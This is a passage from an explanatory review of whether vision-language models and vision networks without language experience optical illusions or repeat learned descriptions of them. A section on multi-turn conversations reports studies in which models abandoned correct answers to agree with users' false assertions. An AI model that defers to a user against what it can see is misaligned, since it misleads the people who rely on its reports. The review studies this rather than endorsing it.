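| Instruction | Content of the prompt for the Müller-Lyer figure |
|---|---|
| False fact | The line that should look shorter is slightly longer. "Even so, which line looks longer?" |
| Neutral | "Which line looks longer?" |
| Warning | The question about looks, with advice not to be fooled by appearances |
| Physical fact | "Which line is actually longer?" |
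| Illusion | The question about looks, with a statement that this is an illusion |
| Kind | The same, with the kind of illusion ("an illusion of length") |
| Name | The same, with the name of the illusion |
| Truth | "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?" |

With three wordings of each instruction and 16 repetitions, there were 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers in a set. Watanabe collected the set four times, once for each of the two models with thinking (extended reasoning) off and once with it on, for 460,800 answers in all. Each answer had to be a single word, such as "top", "bottom" or "same".

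The total overstates the amount of independent evidence. For each combination of illusion, setting and instruction, the 384 answers about images containing the illusion concern only eight drawings.

### Separating an illusion from a habit

A simple count of illusion answers would be misleading, because the question "Even so, which line looks longer?" implies that one of them does. A model that would otherwise have said "same" may therefore name a line, and if it picks one at random, half of its picks will match the illusion.

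For the two-sided illusions, Watanabe therefore looks only at answers that name a side, and calculates

*D* = *n*ᵢₗₗ / (*n*ᵢₗₗ + *n*ₒₜₕₑᵣ),

where *n*ᵢₗₗ is the number of answers that name the side people would choose and *n*ₒₜₕₑᵣ is the number that name the other side. The calculation combines normal and reversed images.

Suppose there are ten normal drawings, with the spreading fins on the top line, and ten reversed drawings, with them on the bottom line. A model that always answers "top" gives the illusion side only for the ten normal drawings, so *D* = 10/20 = 0.5. A model that always chooses the line with spreading fins gets 20/20 = 1. A model with a weaker bias toward "top" might answer "top" for all ten normal drawings and four reversed ones, and "bottom" for the other six. Its *D* is 16/20 = 0.8, so the fins clearly affect its answers despite the bias.

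*D* does not depend on how often the model names a side. A model that answers "same" 18 times out of 20 and names the illusion side twice also gets a *D* of 1. Watanabe counts an effect as stimulus-driven only if at least 10% of the answers name a side and the 95% confidence interval for *D* is entirely above 0.5.

The yes-or-no illusions need a different measure, because reversal leaves the expected answer unchanged. Watanabe subtracts the rate of illusion answers on controls from the rate on normal and reversed images:

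Δ = *p*(illusion answer | normal or reversed) − *p*(illusion answer | control).

A model that reports motion in 95% of the illusion images and 95% of the controls has a Δ of 0. An effect counts as stimulus-driven here if the confidence interval for Δ is above 0.

Δ is the weaker of the two measures. A model gets a high Δ if it recognizes the Hering figure and repeats the usual description but doesn't recognize the control, and the Hering lines without their fan of rays are not well known. Δ can also miss a real effect, because it cannot rise above 0 if the model gives the illusion answer to every control, however strongly the inducers affect the model.

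### What Claude reported

| | Haiku 5.5, thinking off | Haiku 5.5, thinking on | Sonnet 5.5, thinking off | Sonnet 5.5, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion answers to the physical-fact question | 13% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Illusion answers after the truth | 71% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| *D* with the neutral question | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| *D* after the truth | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
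| Stimulus-driven illusions after the truth | 6 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

(The two values of *D* for Sonnet without thinking are averages of Watanabe's results for the individual illusions.)

The models rarely gave illusion answers when asked about physical fact, but they often did when asked about appearance, even after Watanabe told them that the figure was an illusion, its type, its name, or the true answer. For Sonnet with thinking, the confidence interval for *D* after it was told the true answer was 0.74 to 0.96. The average Δ for the yes-or-no illusions was lower, at 0.33, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.57.

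The raw percentages aren't enough. For example, after being told the truth, Haiku without thinking still gave illusion answers 71% of the time, but its *D* was 0.55, so overall its choice of side was little better than chance.

The warning was the only instruction about appearance that reduced illusion answers, and it did so most when the models could think. Someone who hears "don't be fooled" before a question about looks could reasonably conclude that the questioner wants the truth, so a weaker illusion probably explains little of the reduction. In the calls where Sonnet used thinking, *D* was 0.93 with both the warning and the neutral question, so when it named a side, it was equally likely to name the illusion side in both cases.

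The models mostly named the illusion side even when the prompt falsely stated that the other line was longer (*D* was between 0.81 and 0.87). On control images, where the false statement named a side at random, Sonnet contradicted it only 16% of the time. Sonnet evidently tended to follow the statement unless the picture contained an illusion.

Haiku without thinking probably got its high *D* for a different reason. In 69% of its answers on the controls, it chose the side that the statement had *not* named, and Watanabe thinks it read "even so" as signalling a contrast. On illusion images, the side that the false statement doesn't name is always the illusion side, so this reading is enough to raise *D*.

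Thinking raised Haiku's *D* from near chance to almost 0.8, but it also made Haiku more accurate in general. In the controls, Haiku found real 10% differences 77% of the time without thinking and 100% of the time with it. The rise in *D* therefore doesn't settle whether Haiku worked out the illusion side in words. People see one of the Müller-Lyer lines as longer at once, and a similar distortion in Haiku's image vectors should affect its quick answers too, but those answers may have been too inaccurate to show it.

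Sonnet's answers depended much less on thinking. Its *D* for the Müller-Lyer figure was 1.00 without thinking, and when Watanabe allowed thinking, Sonnet used it in only 31% of calls. With the neutral question, *D* was somewhat higher in those calls than in the rest (0.93 against 0.88), but Watanabe didn't control which calls used thinking, so the two groups may have involved different figures.

### An uneven set of illusions

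Sonnet's scores varied by illusion, so its average *D* of 0.85 does not mean that it chose the illusion side 85% of the time on each one. After being told the truth, Sonnet with thinking scored at least 0.98 on eight of the 13 two-sided illusions: the Müller-Lyer, the Ebbinghaus, the checker shadow, simultaneous contrast, colour contrast, the rotating snakes, the Delboeuf figure (a disc in a tight ring looks bigger than the same disc in a wide one) and the Shepard tables (two identical tabletops look different in shape). It scored 0.88 on White's effect, a lightness illusion with stripes, and 0.78 on the Poggendorff figure.

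Sonnet showed no sign of an illusion on the other three figures. It scored 0.50 on both the vertical-horizontal figure and the Jastrow figure (two identical curved shapes, one of which looks bigger), and 0.46 on the Ponzo figure.

The Ponzo result is puzzling, because both a human-like distortion and a learned rule should have produced the illusion. The figure is about as famous as the Müller-Lyer, and its explanation is just as easy to find. Sonnet may have relied on recall of the whole figure. Textbooks usually draw the converging lines so that they meet at the top, which makes the upper bar look longer. A model that picked the upper bar in both the normal and the reversed version would get a *D* of 0.5. A model that picked at random would too, but the two patterns are easy to tell apart in the individual answers, all of which Watanabe released.

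The drawings may also have been at fault. Watanabe did not test them on people, and acknowledges that some may produce an effect that is weaker than expected or different. It is unclear which line should look longer in the reversed vertical-horizontal figure.

Some answers depended on the picture, but in the opposite direction to the illusion people see. After being told the truth, Haiku without thinking had a *D* of 0.01 for colour contrast and 0.22 for the Delboeuf figure. Its colour contrast answers depended on the inducers as consistently as Sonnet's did. With the Delboeuf figure, it may have compared the rings instead of the discs.

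The yes-or-no illusions include the clearest cases of figure recognition. For the Ouchi pattern, the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Fraser spiral, the models gave the illusion answer to the controls in 94% to 100% of calls, whatever the setting. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' thinking showed that they identified the illusion and its "typical" answer before answering.

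In the Kanizsa figure, people see a triangle between discs that have a wedge cut out. In the control, the wedges face outwards, so the triangle disappears, but the models still reported one 90% to 100% of the time. With the neutral question, Sonnet with thinking reported a triangle 45 percentage points less often in the genuine figures than in the controls. Simple recognition wouldn't explain that, but Sonnet may have recognized the genuine figure, remembered that nobody had drawn a triangle, and taken the question to be about fact. The gap shrank to 21 points after Watanabe stated the truth, which made it clearer that the question was about appearance.

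People see the discs in the rotating snakes illusion turn, and the direction depends on the order of the light and dark segments. Sonnet with thinking named the expected direction in 99% of its side answers to the neutral question, while Haiku favoured one direction whatever the order. Watanabe treats Sonnet's result as a sign that the stimulus matters as well as knowledge. But in 92% to 100% of calls, the models also said that the control rotates, and people see the control as still. Sonnet may have recognized the figure as one that turns and then used the order of the segments to work out the direction. Without thinking, it named the expected direction only 61% of the time with the neutral question, which fits that account. In 2018, Watanabe reported that a network trained for prediction reproduces illusory motion, but that network had not learned from descriptions of illusions.

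### What reversal leaves open

Watanabe gives three reasons to think that the answers involve more than remembered facts about famous figures: the drawings were new, the answers reversed when the inducers were reversed, and the models could detect real differences and correctly answered questions about physical fact.

The first two reasons convincingly show that neither a fixed preference for a side nor a fixed description of the whole figure can explain Sonnet's answers on the eight illusions where it scored close to 1. But a learned rule can explain them, because a rule such as "small surrounding circles make a disc look larger" gives the opposite answer when the rings swap places.

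The same rule also explains why a model's answers stay the same after it is told that the discs are equal. The rule describes how the discs look, so their equal size doesn't contradict it. Persistence is surprising in people because knowing the truth doesn't correct what they see. A model using a learned description has no misperception to correct, so it can report both that the discs are equal and that one looks bigger. A person who had read about the Ebbinghaus figure but never seen one could do the same.

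Telling the model a false fact does not separate the explanations either. Someone who knew the illusion from psychology textbooks would answer as Sonnet did, following the false statement on the controls and ignoring it on the illusions. A control contains nothing that could cause an illusion, so the line said to be longer should also look longer, and it makes sense to name that line. When the picture contains fins, the reader would apply the textbook rule about fins instead.

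The third reason is less secure than the other two. The two targets really were equal in every normal and reversed image for a two-sided comparison of size or shade. Watanabe used the 10% differences only in control images, for 11 of the illusions. "Same" was therefore the right answer to the factual question about these figures, and since it is also the textbook answer, a model could have recalled it.

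Watanabe's detection rates for real differences (77% to 100%) come from the neutral question about appearance. They show that the models could see a 10% difference without the inducers, but not that the models would report it when asked which line is *actually* longer. A model that answered "same" to every factual question would match the published results. An older model did something similar in an example from Shinozaki and colleagues. It was shown discs of different sizes inside the Ebbinghaus rings, mistook the image for the genuine illusion, and concluded that the discs were the same size.

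Testing models on illusions in which the objects really do differ would settle this. If one disc is 10% larger but its rings make it look smaller, "Which disc is larger?" and "Which disc looks larger?" have different answers, and neither answer is "same".

The phrase "even so" causes another problem. Watanabe relies on *D* to deal with the pressure to name a side, but *D* cancels random choices, not informed ones. A model that detects no difference can infer from the question that there is supposed to be one and use learned information about illusions to choose the expected side, which would give it a *D* of 1.

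Some evidence suggests that the wording elicits illusion answers. In the scintillating grid, people see dark spots flash at the crossings of grey lines. With the neutral question, the models almost never gave the illusion answer to the control version, in which people would see no flashing spots. After being told the truth, Sonnet with thinking had a Δ of −0.28 for this illusion, which is possible only if it gave the illusion answer to at least 28% of the same control pictures.

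Watanabe writes that the contrast between answers about fact and answers about looks resembles the cognitive impenetrability of human illusions, but that the models may equally have learned how people describe such figures: "Our data cannot tell these apart." This conclusion is right, and the reliance on one-word answers makes it hard to go further. A *D* of 1.00 gives the direction of an effect but not its size, so we cannot check whether longer fins made the reported illusion stronger, as they do in people.

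### Other companies' models

No one seems to have published results from running the instruction ladder on other developers' models, but Chen (2026) made a useful comparison in *Telling Is Not Seeing* with Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Chen used the software from an earlier study of 256 people to recreate pictures of ten types of illusion, then asked the models factual questions about them, such as "Which red line is longer?"

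The surroundings favour the correct answer in some of the pictures and the wrong answer in others. Chen defines the illusion effect as the error rate on the misleading pictures minus the error rate on the helpful ones. If people got 40% of the misleading pictures wrong and 10% of the helpful ones, their effect would be 30 percentage points. A model with error rates of 8% and 5% would have an effect of 3 points, a tenth of the human effect.

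| | Illusion effect in the model's own answers, relative to people | Illusion effect in its estimates of people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 85% |

For the second column, each model estimated the percentage of adults who would choose each option. These estimates also tracked which individual pictures mislead people, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.76, compared with 0.10 to 0.30 for the models' own answers.

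In Chen's pictures, unlike Watanabe's, there is a correct side to choose while the inducers are in place, so remembering that the lines in a famous figure are equal would not help. People make mistakes on this task because the illusion distorts their judgement of size, and a model with a similar distortion should make them too. Opus 5.5 showed hardly any sign of such a distortion, but it could predict fairly well how the same pictures affect people. That ability is enough for a model to give human-like appearance reports.

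This is the best evidence so far that recent Claude models' appearance reports come from a learned description rather than a distortion, but it is indirect. Chen tested Opus, not Sonnet or Haiku, and never asked how the pictures looked to the model. Each model also gave its own answer and its estimate of how people would answer in the same reply, and asking for the estimate may have made the model more likely to treat the picture as a trick.

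Gemini and GPT-6 Sol predicted that people would show almost no Poggendorff effect, although the figure misleads them strongly, and Opus and Gemini overestimated the weak Zöllner effect by a factor of four or five. If a model made the same mistakes when reporting how these figures look, that would be a good reason to attribute its reports to its beliefs about people.

Text alone can also produce an illusion. When Chen told Gemini to answer as a young adult, its illusion effect rose from 20% to 84% of the human value, and its errors shifted towards the pictures that mislead people. The same kind of instruction barely affected Opus or GPT-6 Sol. Chen describes Gemini's change as recall of the known effect, which is plausible because the pictures were the same with and without the persona.

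One older open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, did show something like a distortion, with a Müller-Lyer effect 99% as large as the human one. But only the outward fins contributed to Qwen's effect, whereas both kinds contribute in people. When Chen asked for lengths in pixels, Qwen added about half a pixel for every pixel of outward fin, and moving the fins 24 pixels away from the line removed 82% of the effect. Qwen was including part of the fins in the line's length, an error that would also give a *D* well above 0.5 on Watanabe's test. So even a measurable, stimulus-driven error as large as the human illusion need not have the same cause.

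Another open model gave way when it heard the truth. Watanabe and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B about their little-known figure, in which a slanted line points at the top dot in a column of 11 but people choose a lower one. They added various sentences to the question and ran each version 20 times:

| Added to the question | Average answer (1 is correct) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.45 |
| The name "Watanabe Illusion" | 5.35 |
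| A statement that the image contains a visual illusion | 5.35 |
| An instruction to ignore prior knowledge and use only the geometry | 5.20 |
| An instruction to describe the slope first | 5.10 |
| A hint that such lines usually hit a dot near the top | 4.20 |
| The correct answer, and a request for the model's own independent estimate | 1.35 |

They also tried 390 short introductions that gave the model an identity, a setting or a mood, such as a poet, a dense fog or a quiet Sunday coffee. The average answer stayed between 5.52 and 6.40.

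Watanabe and colleagues compare this resistance to the way people see an illusion while knowing that it is one. But knowing the truth should leave a person's impression unchanged, whereas in the last line of the table it moved the model's answer almost all the way to the correct dot, even though the prompt asked for an independent visual estimate. The model's steady answers under the other prompts aren't strong evidence of an illusion either. If the model was just choosing the middle of the column, telling it the figure's name wouldn't be expected to change its answer.

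The wording may explain some of the contrast with Claude. Watanabe asked Claude which line *looks* longer, whereas Qwen was asked which dot the line *would hit*, and a person who had just heard the answer to that second question might well repeat it. Familiarity may matter too. After being told that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal, a model can still draw on a standard description of how they look. The Watanabe illusion has hardly any such description, so Qwen may have had only the stated answer to use. Running the full ladder on little-known illusions would test whether familiarity matters.

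### Stating the truth later in a conversation

Watanabe gave the truth and the question in a single message, whereas a person who measures the lines has already seen them as unequal before looking again. An equivalent test for a VLM would ask how the figure looks, state the truth in the next message, and repeat the question. Studies of other kinds of images show that such a conversation would add other problems.

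The most obvious one is deference to the user. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked five models about clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs of people. They kept the questions that a model had answered correctly, then asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways, ranging from a bare statement to an appeal to authority.

When a bare statement came as a second message, the models switched to the wrong answer between 31.3% (Grok-4.2-Reasoning) and 68.1% (GPT-5.4-Mini) of the time. Averaged over all five kinds of pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in more often in a continuing conversation (51.2%) than when the question and the pressure came together (40.1%), while Grok gave in less often in a conversation (10.8%, compared with 36.9%). Results from single messages, like Watanabe's, may therefore not carry over to conversations, and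 the direction of the change could differ between models.

If a model first says that the top line looks longer, then answers "same" after being told the lines are equal, it may only be agreeing with the user. A tester could check for this by making a false statement about a control image in the same kind of conversation, as Watanabe did within a single message. Even then, a model can go along with a statement for the sake of the conversation. In *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the user kept misdescribing an object in a picture during ten-turn dialogues with 20 models. The models corrected about 56% of mistakes about what the object was and only 15% of mistakes about where it was. Ma and colleagues point out that a model that doesn't object may have missed the mistake or may be cooperating.

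A model may also do the opposite and stand by an answer because it has already given it. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), five open models tended to repeat and extend their earlier claims when the conversation was in their context, and made more false claims about the images. If a model reports three times in one conversation that the top line looks longer, the second and third reports are not independent of the first.

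Asking the model to look again may reduce the influence of the earlier text. In *MM-Snowball* (2026), accuracy dropped sharply over five turns of misleading conversation. On the sixth turn, the user told the model to go back to the image, and nearly all the models recovered substantially. The visual information had evidently remained available despite the misleading text.

A stricter check is to change the image without telling the model. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tested this by replacing the picture after the model's first answer and leaving that answer in the conversation. When the model continued its response with a remark about checking the image, its accuracy on the new picture ranged from 34.1% to 61.3% across four comparisons. When the user asked it in a new message to re-examine the picture, accuracy ranged from 58.2% to 85.4%.

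The same method would suit illusions well. After a model reports that the top Müller-Lyer line looks longer, the tester could swap in the reversed figure, tell the model that the lines are equal, and ask again. The answer would be "top" if the model repeats itself, "same" if it defers to the user, and "bottom" if its answer depends on the fins. "Bottom" could still come from a learned rule, but it would at least show that the model had used the new picture.

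## Illusions in vision networks that have no language

A VLM that has learned how people describe the Ebbinghaus figure can report the illusion even if its vision is accurate. A network that has never learned from captions can't repeat such descriptions, so if it represents the disc among small circles as bigger than an identical disc among large ones, the cause must be the statistics of its training images, its architecture or the task it learned, unless the result is an artifact of how it was measured.

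These networks can't answer questions about how a figure looks, so researchers test them for illusions in other ways. Some train a small readout to estimate a size from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce for an image. Others examine the pictures or motion that the network generates.

### Reading a size from a network's activations

Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *MindSet*, use a readout of this kind in what they call the decoder method. (This decoder has nothing to do with the language decoder of a VLM.) It is part of MindSet: Vision, a toolbox for testing networks on 30 findings from the psychology of vision. For the Müller-Lyer figure, the method has five steps:

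1. Take a trained network and freeze its weights.
2. Show it about 5,000 scrambled images, in which the line varies in length and the fins lie scattered around the canvas, detached from the line. Record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a readout to estimate the line's length from those activations.
4. Show the network the real figure, with the fins attached, and apply the readout without further training.
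5. Compare the readout's errors for fins that spread outwards and fins that fold inwards.

The readout is linear. If **a** is the list of activations, it computes

*ŷ* = **w** · **a** + *b*,

where training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. With *y* as the true length, the percentage error is

*e* = 100 × (*ŷ* − *y*) / *y*.

Suppose the line is 100 pixels long and the readout gives 106 with outward fins and 95 with inward fins. The errors are +6% and −5%, which is the human pattern.

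Because the scrambled images contain fins, the readout learns to estimate length with fins in the picture, but it cannot learn a correction for the illusion. A readout trained on the real figure and the true lengths could learn to cancel a consistent distortion, and its estimates would then look accurate.

For the Ebbinghaus figure, the training images show a red disc with white circles of random sizes scattered over the canvas, and the test images surround the disc with either large or small circles. For the Jastrow figure, the readout learns from arcs placed apart at random, and the test images show two equal arcs stacked so that people see the lower one as bigger.

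Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks from six families and trained a separate readout for every convolutional and linear layer. Their main results come from the layer with the largest effect in each network, but their appendix covers all the layers and gives a rather different picture:

| Figure | Layer with the largest effect | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer | No human-like effect in most networks | Human-like errors at some layers of some networks |
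| Ebbinghaus | Mixed | The network that best separates the two figures, among those with reasonable estimates, errs in the opposite direction to people |
| Jastrow | Human-like direction in most networks, but some estimates are ten times the true size | No systematic effect in any network |

Choosing the layer with the largest effect is a poor way to look for an illusion, as Biscione and colleagues acknowledge. A network has dozens of layers, and one may well show a large effect by chance. Significance tests don't help, because the researchers treated each image as a participant, which made nearly every comparison highly significant, including many in the wrong direction.

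The bigger problem is that most readouts failed on the test images, and some estimated sizes below zero. If a readout can't measure the disc, it can't show whether the surrounding circles distort its size, so the results are equally uncertain whether or not they suggest an illusion. Biscione and colleagues suspect that the readouts were too simple or needed more training.

The largest of three DeiT networks, a type of vision transformer, gave the most human-like result. In its middle layers, the readout overestimated the length of lines with outward fins and underestimated the length of lines with inward fins. This network had learned from photographs labelled with object categories, so captions can't explain the errors.

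However, a readout could make the same errors for a simpler reason. If it counted part of each outward fin as line, as Qwen2.5-VL-72B did in Chen's test, it would overestimate those lines, and a general tendency to guess too short would explain its errors on the others. Biscione and colleagues note that a human-like effect should grow as the fins become sharper, but the overestimate from counting fins as line could also grow, because sharper outward fins reach further beyond the end of the line. Moving the fins a short distance away from the line, as Chen did, would be a better check.

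### Networks that restore or complete images

Most of the early evidence for illusions in networks without language involved colour and brightness. In 2019 Gomez-Villa and colleagues trained convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels, to remove noise and blur from pictures. They then gave the networks illusions and measured the colours in the output. The restored images showed shifts in brightness and colour consistent with human perception, according to a summary in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (Ranka and Chopra, 2026).

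Even without captions, a network that removes noise has to estimate each pixel partly from its surroundings. It can therefore give different estimates for two identical grey patches with different surroundings.

Benjamin and colleagues reported in the same year that networks trained only to recognize objects in photographs shared some human biases. According to Yang and colleagues, the networks' outputs showed human-like tendencies for illusions of brightness and size contrast. One explanation is that brains and networks must both extract the most useful information from limited input, so they come to rely on similar shortcuts.

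Ranka and Chopra looked for the effects of illusions inside six denoising models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Their main model was trained only on photographs of churches. They used 35 colour illusions from the dataset by Zhang, Pan and colleagues. For each image, they calculated the difference in activation between the two identically coloured regions. They then divided the average difference by its standard deviation to get Cohen's *d*, which was 0.66 at the middle layer, where the image is most compressed. All six denoising models reached at least 0.5 at some layer, while three networks trained for other tasks never exceeded 0.5.

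The difference in activation was two to four times as large as in matched images without the inducers, but 35 images were too few for a conclusive comparison. For Ebbinghaus figures at ten strengths, the effect in one layer rose closely with the strength of the illusion (a rank correlation of 0.98). Untrained networks also reached correlations of about 0.95 in size, but these were positive or negative depending on the random starting weights. Because the surroundings also differ more in stronger illusions, a high correlation is weak evidence by itself.

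Activations can also differ without a difference in represented colour or size. A layer may respond differently to two identical discs because of the circles around them, while still representing the discs as equal in size. The decoder method is better here, at least in principle, because it outputs an estimate of size.

Ranka and Chopra then tested whether these activations affected the output. Switching off 140 illusion-sensitive channels reduced the difference in the next layer they examined by 44%, compared with 5% for random sets of channels. The median reduction was 22% when they chose the channels without using the test image. But copying activations from an illusion into the processing of a matched image without inducers did not measurably change the output pixels. Switching off the sensitive channels in the middle layer also disturbed the output less than switching off random ones.

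Ranka and Chopra call these representations "perceptual phantoms". The name slightly overstates the finding, given the doubt about what the activations represent, but the experiment is a useful warning that a human-like pattern in one layer may have no effect on the network's output. This may not be true of all restoration networks, since Gomez-Villa and colleagues found their shifts in the output itself.

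Vision networks long failed clearly on illusory contours, such as the edges people see in a Kanizsa triangle. *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the early work. In 2018 Baker and colleagues compared how networks and people use real and illusory contours, and concluded that the networks did not genuinely perceive the illusory ones. Fan and colleagues later tested 109 models on handwritten digits whose outlines exist only as offsets between sets of parallel lines, and most models were close to random guessing. In two other studies, networks with feedback from later to earlier layers did better on the Kanizsa square. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also built a network with feedback connections, and report large gains on Fan's digits.

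Newer self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, can complete some of these figures. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, studied masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of photographs. They trained one copy of a trained model further on 100,000 ordinary photographs, and another copy on altered versions that kept much of the texture but disrupted the shapes of whole objects. They then hid the gaps between the corner pieces of 20 Kanizsa-type figures and measured how well each copy restored the implied edges.

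Their measure, F1, combines precision *P*, the share of reconstructed edges that are in the right place, with recall *R*, the share of the implied edges that the model found:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The copy trained on ordinary photographs averaged 0.52, and the other copy averaged 0.26. Both started from the same model and were tested on the same images, so the difference must come from the later training. This is good evidence that the structure of training images affects how a network completes a figure.

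The edge that the autoencoder filled in is weaker evidence of an illusion, because the researchers hid the gaps from it. People see the edges of a Kanizsa triangle even though they can see that the gaps are blank. The autoencoder never received the gaps, so the edge was its prediction of missing pixels. A closer test would leave the gaps visible and look for signs of an edge in the activations.

### Motion in still pictures

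The best-known positive result concerns the rotating snakes illusion. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) trained PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video, on footage from cameras that visitors wore on their caps at Disney World. They then gave it 20 identical frames of the snakes and had it predict what would come next. An algorithm that measures motion between frames found rotation in the predictions, in the direction people see, and none for a similar pattern that looks still to people.

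*Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans* (Sinapayen and Watanabe, 2021) used predictive networks to generate new illusions, and people saw motion in these too. That result is harder to dismiss as a coincidence than a network and people responding alike to one famous picture.

But the original finding did not replicate consistently. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, first reproduced it with a trained network that Watanabe's group had shared. The same network predicted no rotation for a greyscale version of the snakes, which people do see as moving. Kirubeswaran and Storrs then trained ten more copies on the same videos, changing only the random starting weights. The copies varied widely in whether they reproduced the illusion, and none predicted motion for the greyscale version.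 Training on greyscale videos did not help.

This is a problem for any claim based on a single network. People vary in how strongly they experience an illusion, but nearly everyone sees the common ones in the same direction. If ten copies with the same architecture and training data disagree, the architecture and data are not enough to explain why one copy behaves like a person. The same caution applies to the results of Li and colleagues, who report variation between figures but not between training runs.

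Later results have been mixed. Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rotating Snakes Illusion Reveals Limitations of Visual-Motion Models in Explaining Human Vision*, tested seven models that estimate motion between video frames. None produced the continuous rotation that people see. The Dual model, which is based on motion-processing areas of the brain, produced patches of rotation in the right direction for the greyscale snakes but in the wrong direction for a blue and yellow version.

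*Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions* (Cheng, Rosario and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that tested ten models. Dual again came closest on the snakes, though the match was only partial. Its response was strongest when the researchers shifted the picture slightly, as tiny eye movements would. Models with simple motion detectors accounted well for the Ouchi pattern, but no model did well on a third type of illusion, central drift.

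These results make it less likely that a VLM reports motion for the same reason people do. Small shifts of the image on the retina seem to contribute to both illusions, and a VLM given one still image has no such shifts. The Claude models in Watanabe's instruction-ladder study also reported motion in nearly all the Ouchi controls, so even if a visual mechanism for an illusion exists, a VLM's answer may not come from it.

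Training on real video doesn't guarantee a human-like result either. In *Video DNNs do not see motion illusions*, Maechler and Soni (2025) used the double-drift illusion, in which a striped patch travels along one path while its stripes move at right angles to it. People who view the patch from the corner of the eye see it follow a slanted path. The researchers compared the networks' activations for this display with those for patches that really followed the slanted path. If a network shared the illusion, the two should have been similar in later layers, but the activations reflected the physical path at every layer, even after the researchers blurred the video to imitate peripheral vision. They published detailed results for only one network, which had learned to classify human actions.

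The most informative recent result comes from Benham's top, a black-and-white disc that people see in faint colours when it spins. The National Institute for Basic Biology's *Why Do We See Colors in a Black-and-White Top?* (2026) describes how Ueda, Sinapayen and Watanabe showed the top to a network trained to predict video. The network predicted frames that contained colour, although the input had none.

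The researchers also replaced the natural scenes in the training videos with computer graphics, then with simple animations of moving red, green and blue squares. The colours that the network added to the top changed with the colours of the moving objects in the videos. The study's preprint, *Predictive Networks Generate Motion-Induced Color Illusions*, proposes that the network learns which colours go with which movements, then treats the black arcs as moving objects with those colours.

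Here the illusion changed when the experimenters altered the image statistics, which is much stronger evidence about its cause than a resemblance to human vision. It is less certain how closely the colours match the ones people see. Nautilus' *AI Can See Optical Illusions* (2026) reports a match even when the top spins the other way, but the institute's own account doesn't include that result. The institute suggests only that learned associations may contribute to the human illusion, alongside processes in the retina.

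### From vision networks to the encoders in VLMs

A VLM's vision encoder resembles these networks more than the whole VLM does, but it is not always free of language. Many VLMs use encoders trained with CLIP or similar methods, which teach a network to match images with their captions. Such an encoder can't generate an explanation of the Ebbinghaus figure, but its vectors may well reflect the content of captions for such pictures. A distortion in those vectors would be visual in the sense that it arises before the language decoder, but it could still result partly from human descriptions.

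One of the vision transformers that Biscione and colleagues tested began as a CLIP encoder, and some of their other networks learned from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. All the vision transformers then had further training on labelled photographs. As a group, the vision transformers and the DeiT networks gave the most plausible Müller-Lyer estimates, with human-like errors at some layers. This suggests that the kind of encoder VLMs use could distort length, but the evidence is weak because of the further training and the unreliable readouts.

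Watanabe and colleagues applied a similar method to the encoder of a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. When this model was shown a slanted line pointing at the top dot in a column of 11, it usually chose a dot near the middle. They trained linear readouts on 68 images with lines at different angles. The readouts estimated the line's angle with an average error of 2.2 degrees from the encoder's last layer and 2.4 degrees from the vectors that the language decoder receives. Another readout estimated which dot the line would hit, with an average error of about 0.6 of a dot.

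The model's own answers were much worse, off by 4.2 dots when it counted from the top and 5.6 when it counted from the bottom. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the encoder passes on accurate information and that the bias probably arises later.

The first part of that conclusion is well supported if it means that the information was available. The encoder kept the angle of the line, so a loss of that information can't explain why the model missed the top dot. But the encoder could still have distorted the angle, even though the readout was accurate. Suppose it represented every line as 20% closer to horizontal than it really is. A readout trained to give the true angles would learn to correct for this by multiplying by 1.25. In people, the illusion probably comes from a similar distortion, a general tendency to see nearly horizontal lines as more horizontal than they are.

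MindSet: Vision avoids this problem by training the readout on scrambled images and testing it on the illusion. Training images without the distortion are harder to find for a tendency that affects every slanted line. The Ebbinghaus and Müller-Lyer figures would be better for testing VLM encoders, because the tester can scatter the inducers. One could train a readout on an open model's encoder, check that the readout gives sensible sizes for new figures, and then compare its errors with the model's appearance reports for the same images.

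Even a close match would not show where a VLM's answer comes from, because the answer has more than one possible source. The encoder might represent the disc among small circles as larger while the language decoder answers from a learned description instead, and the two would still agree. Li and colleagues found that a network's output can depend on both its encoder and its decoder. They scored how a masked autoencoder, which has both parts, completed an unfinished cross, from −1 for continuing the nearby edge to 1 for restoring the missing arm. The copy trained on ordinary photographs scored 0.83. When they kept its encoder but used the decoder from the other copy, the score fell to −0.59. The score may have fallen partly because the two parts had not been trained together, but the encoder alone clearly did not determine the result.

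To find out whether a VLM's report depends on a distortion in its encoder, researchers would have to change the relevant vectors and see whether the answer changes, as in activation patching.

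## How image evidence and learned knowledge compete inside the model

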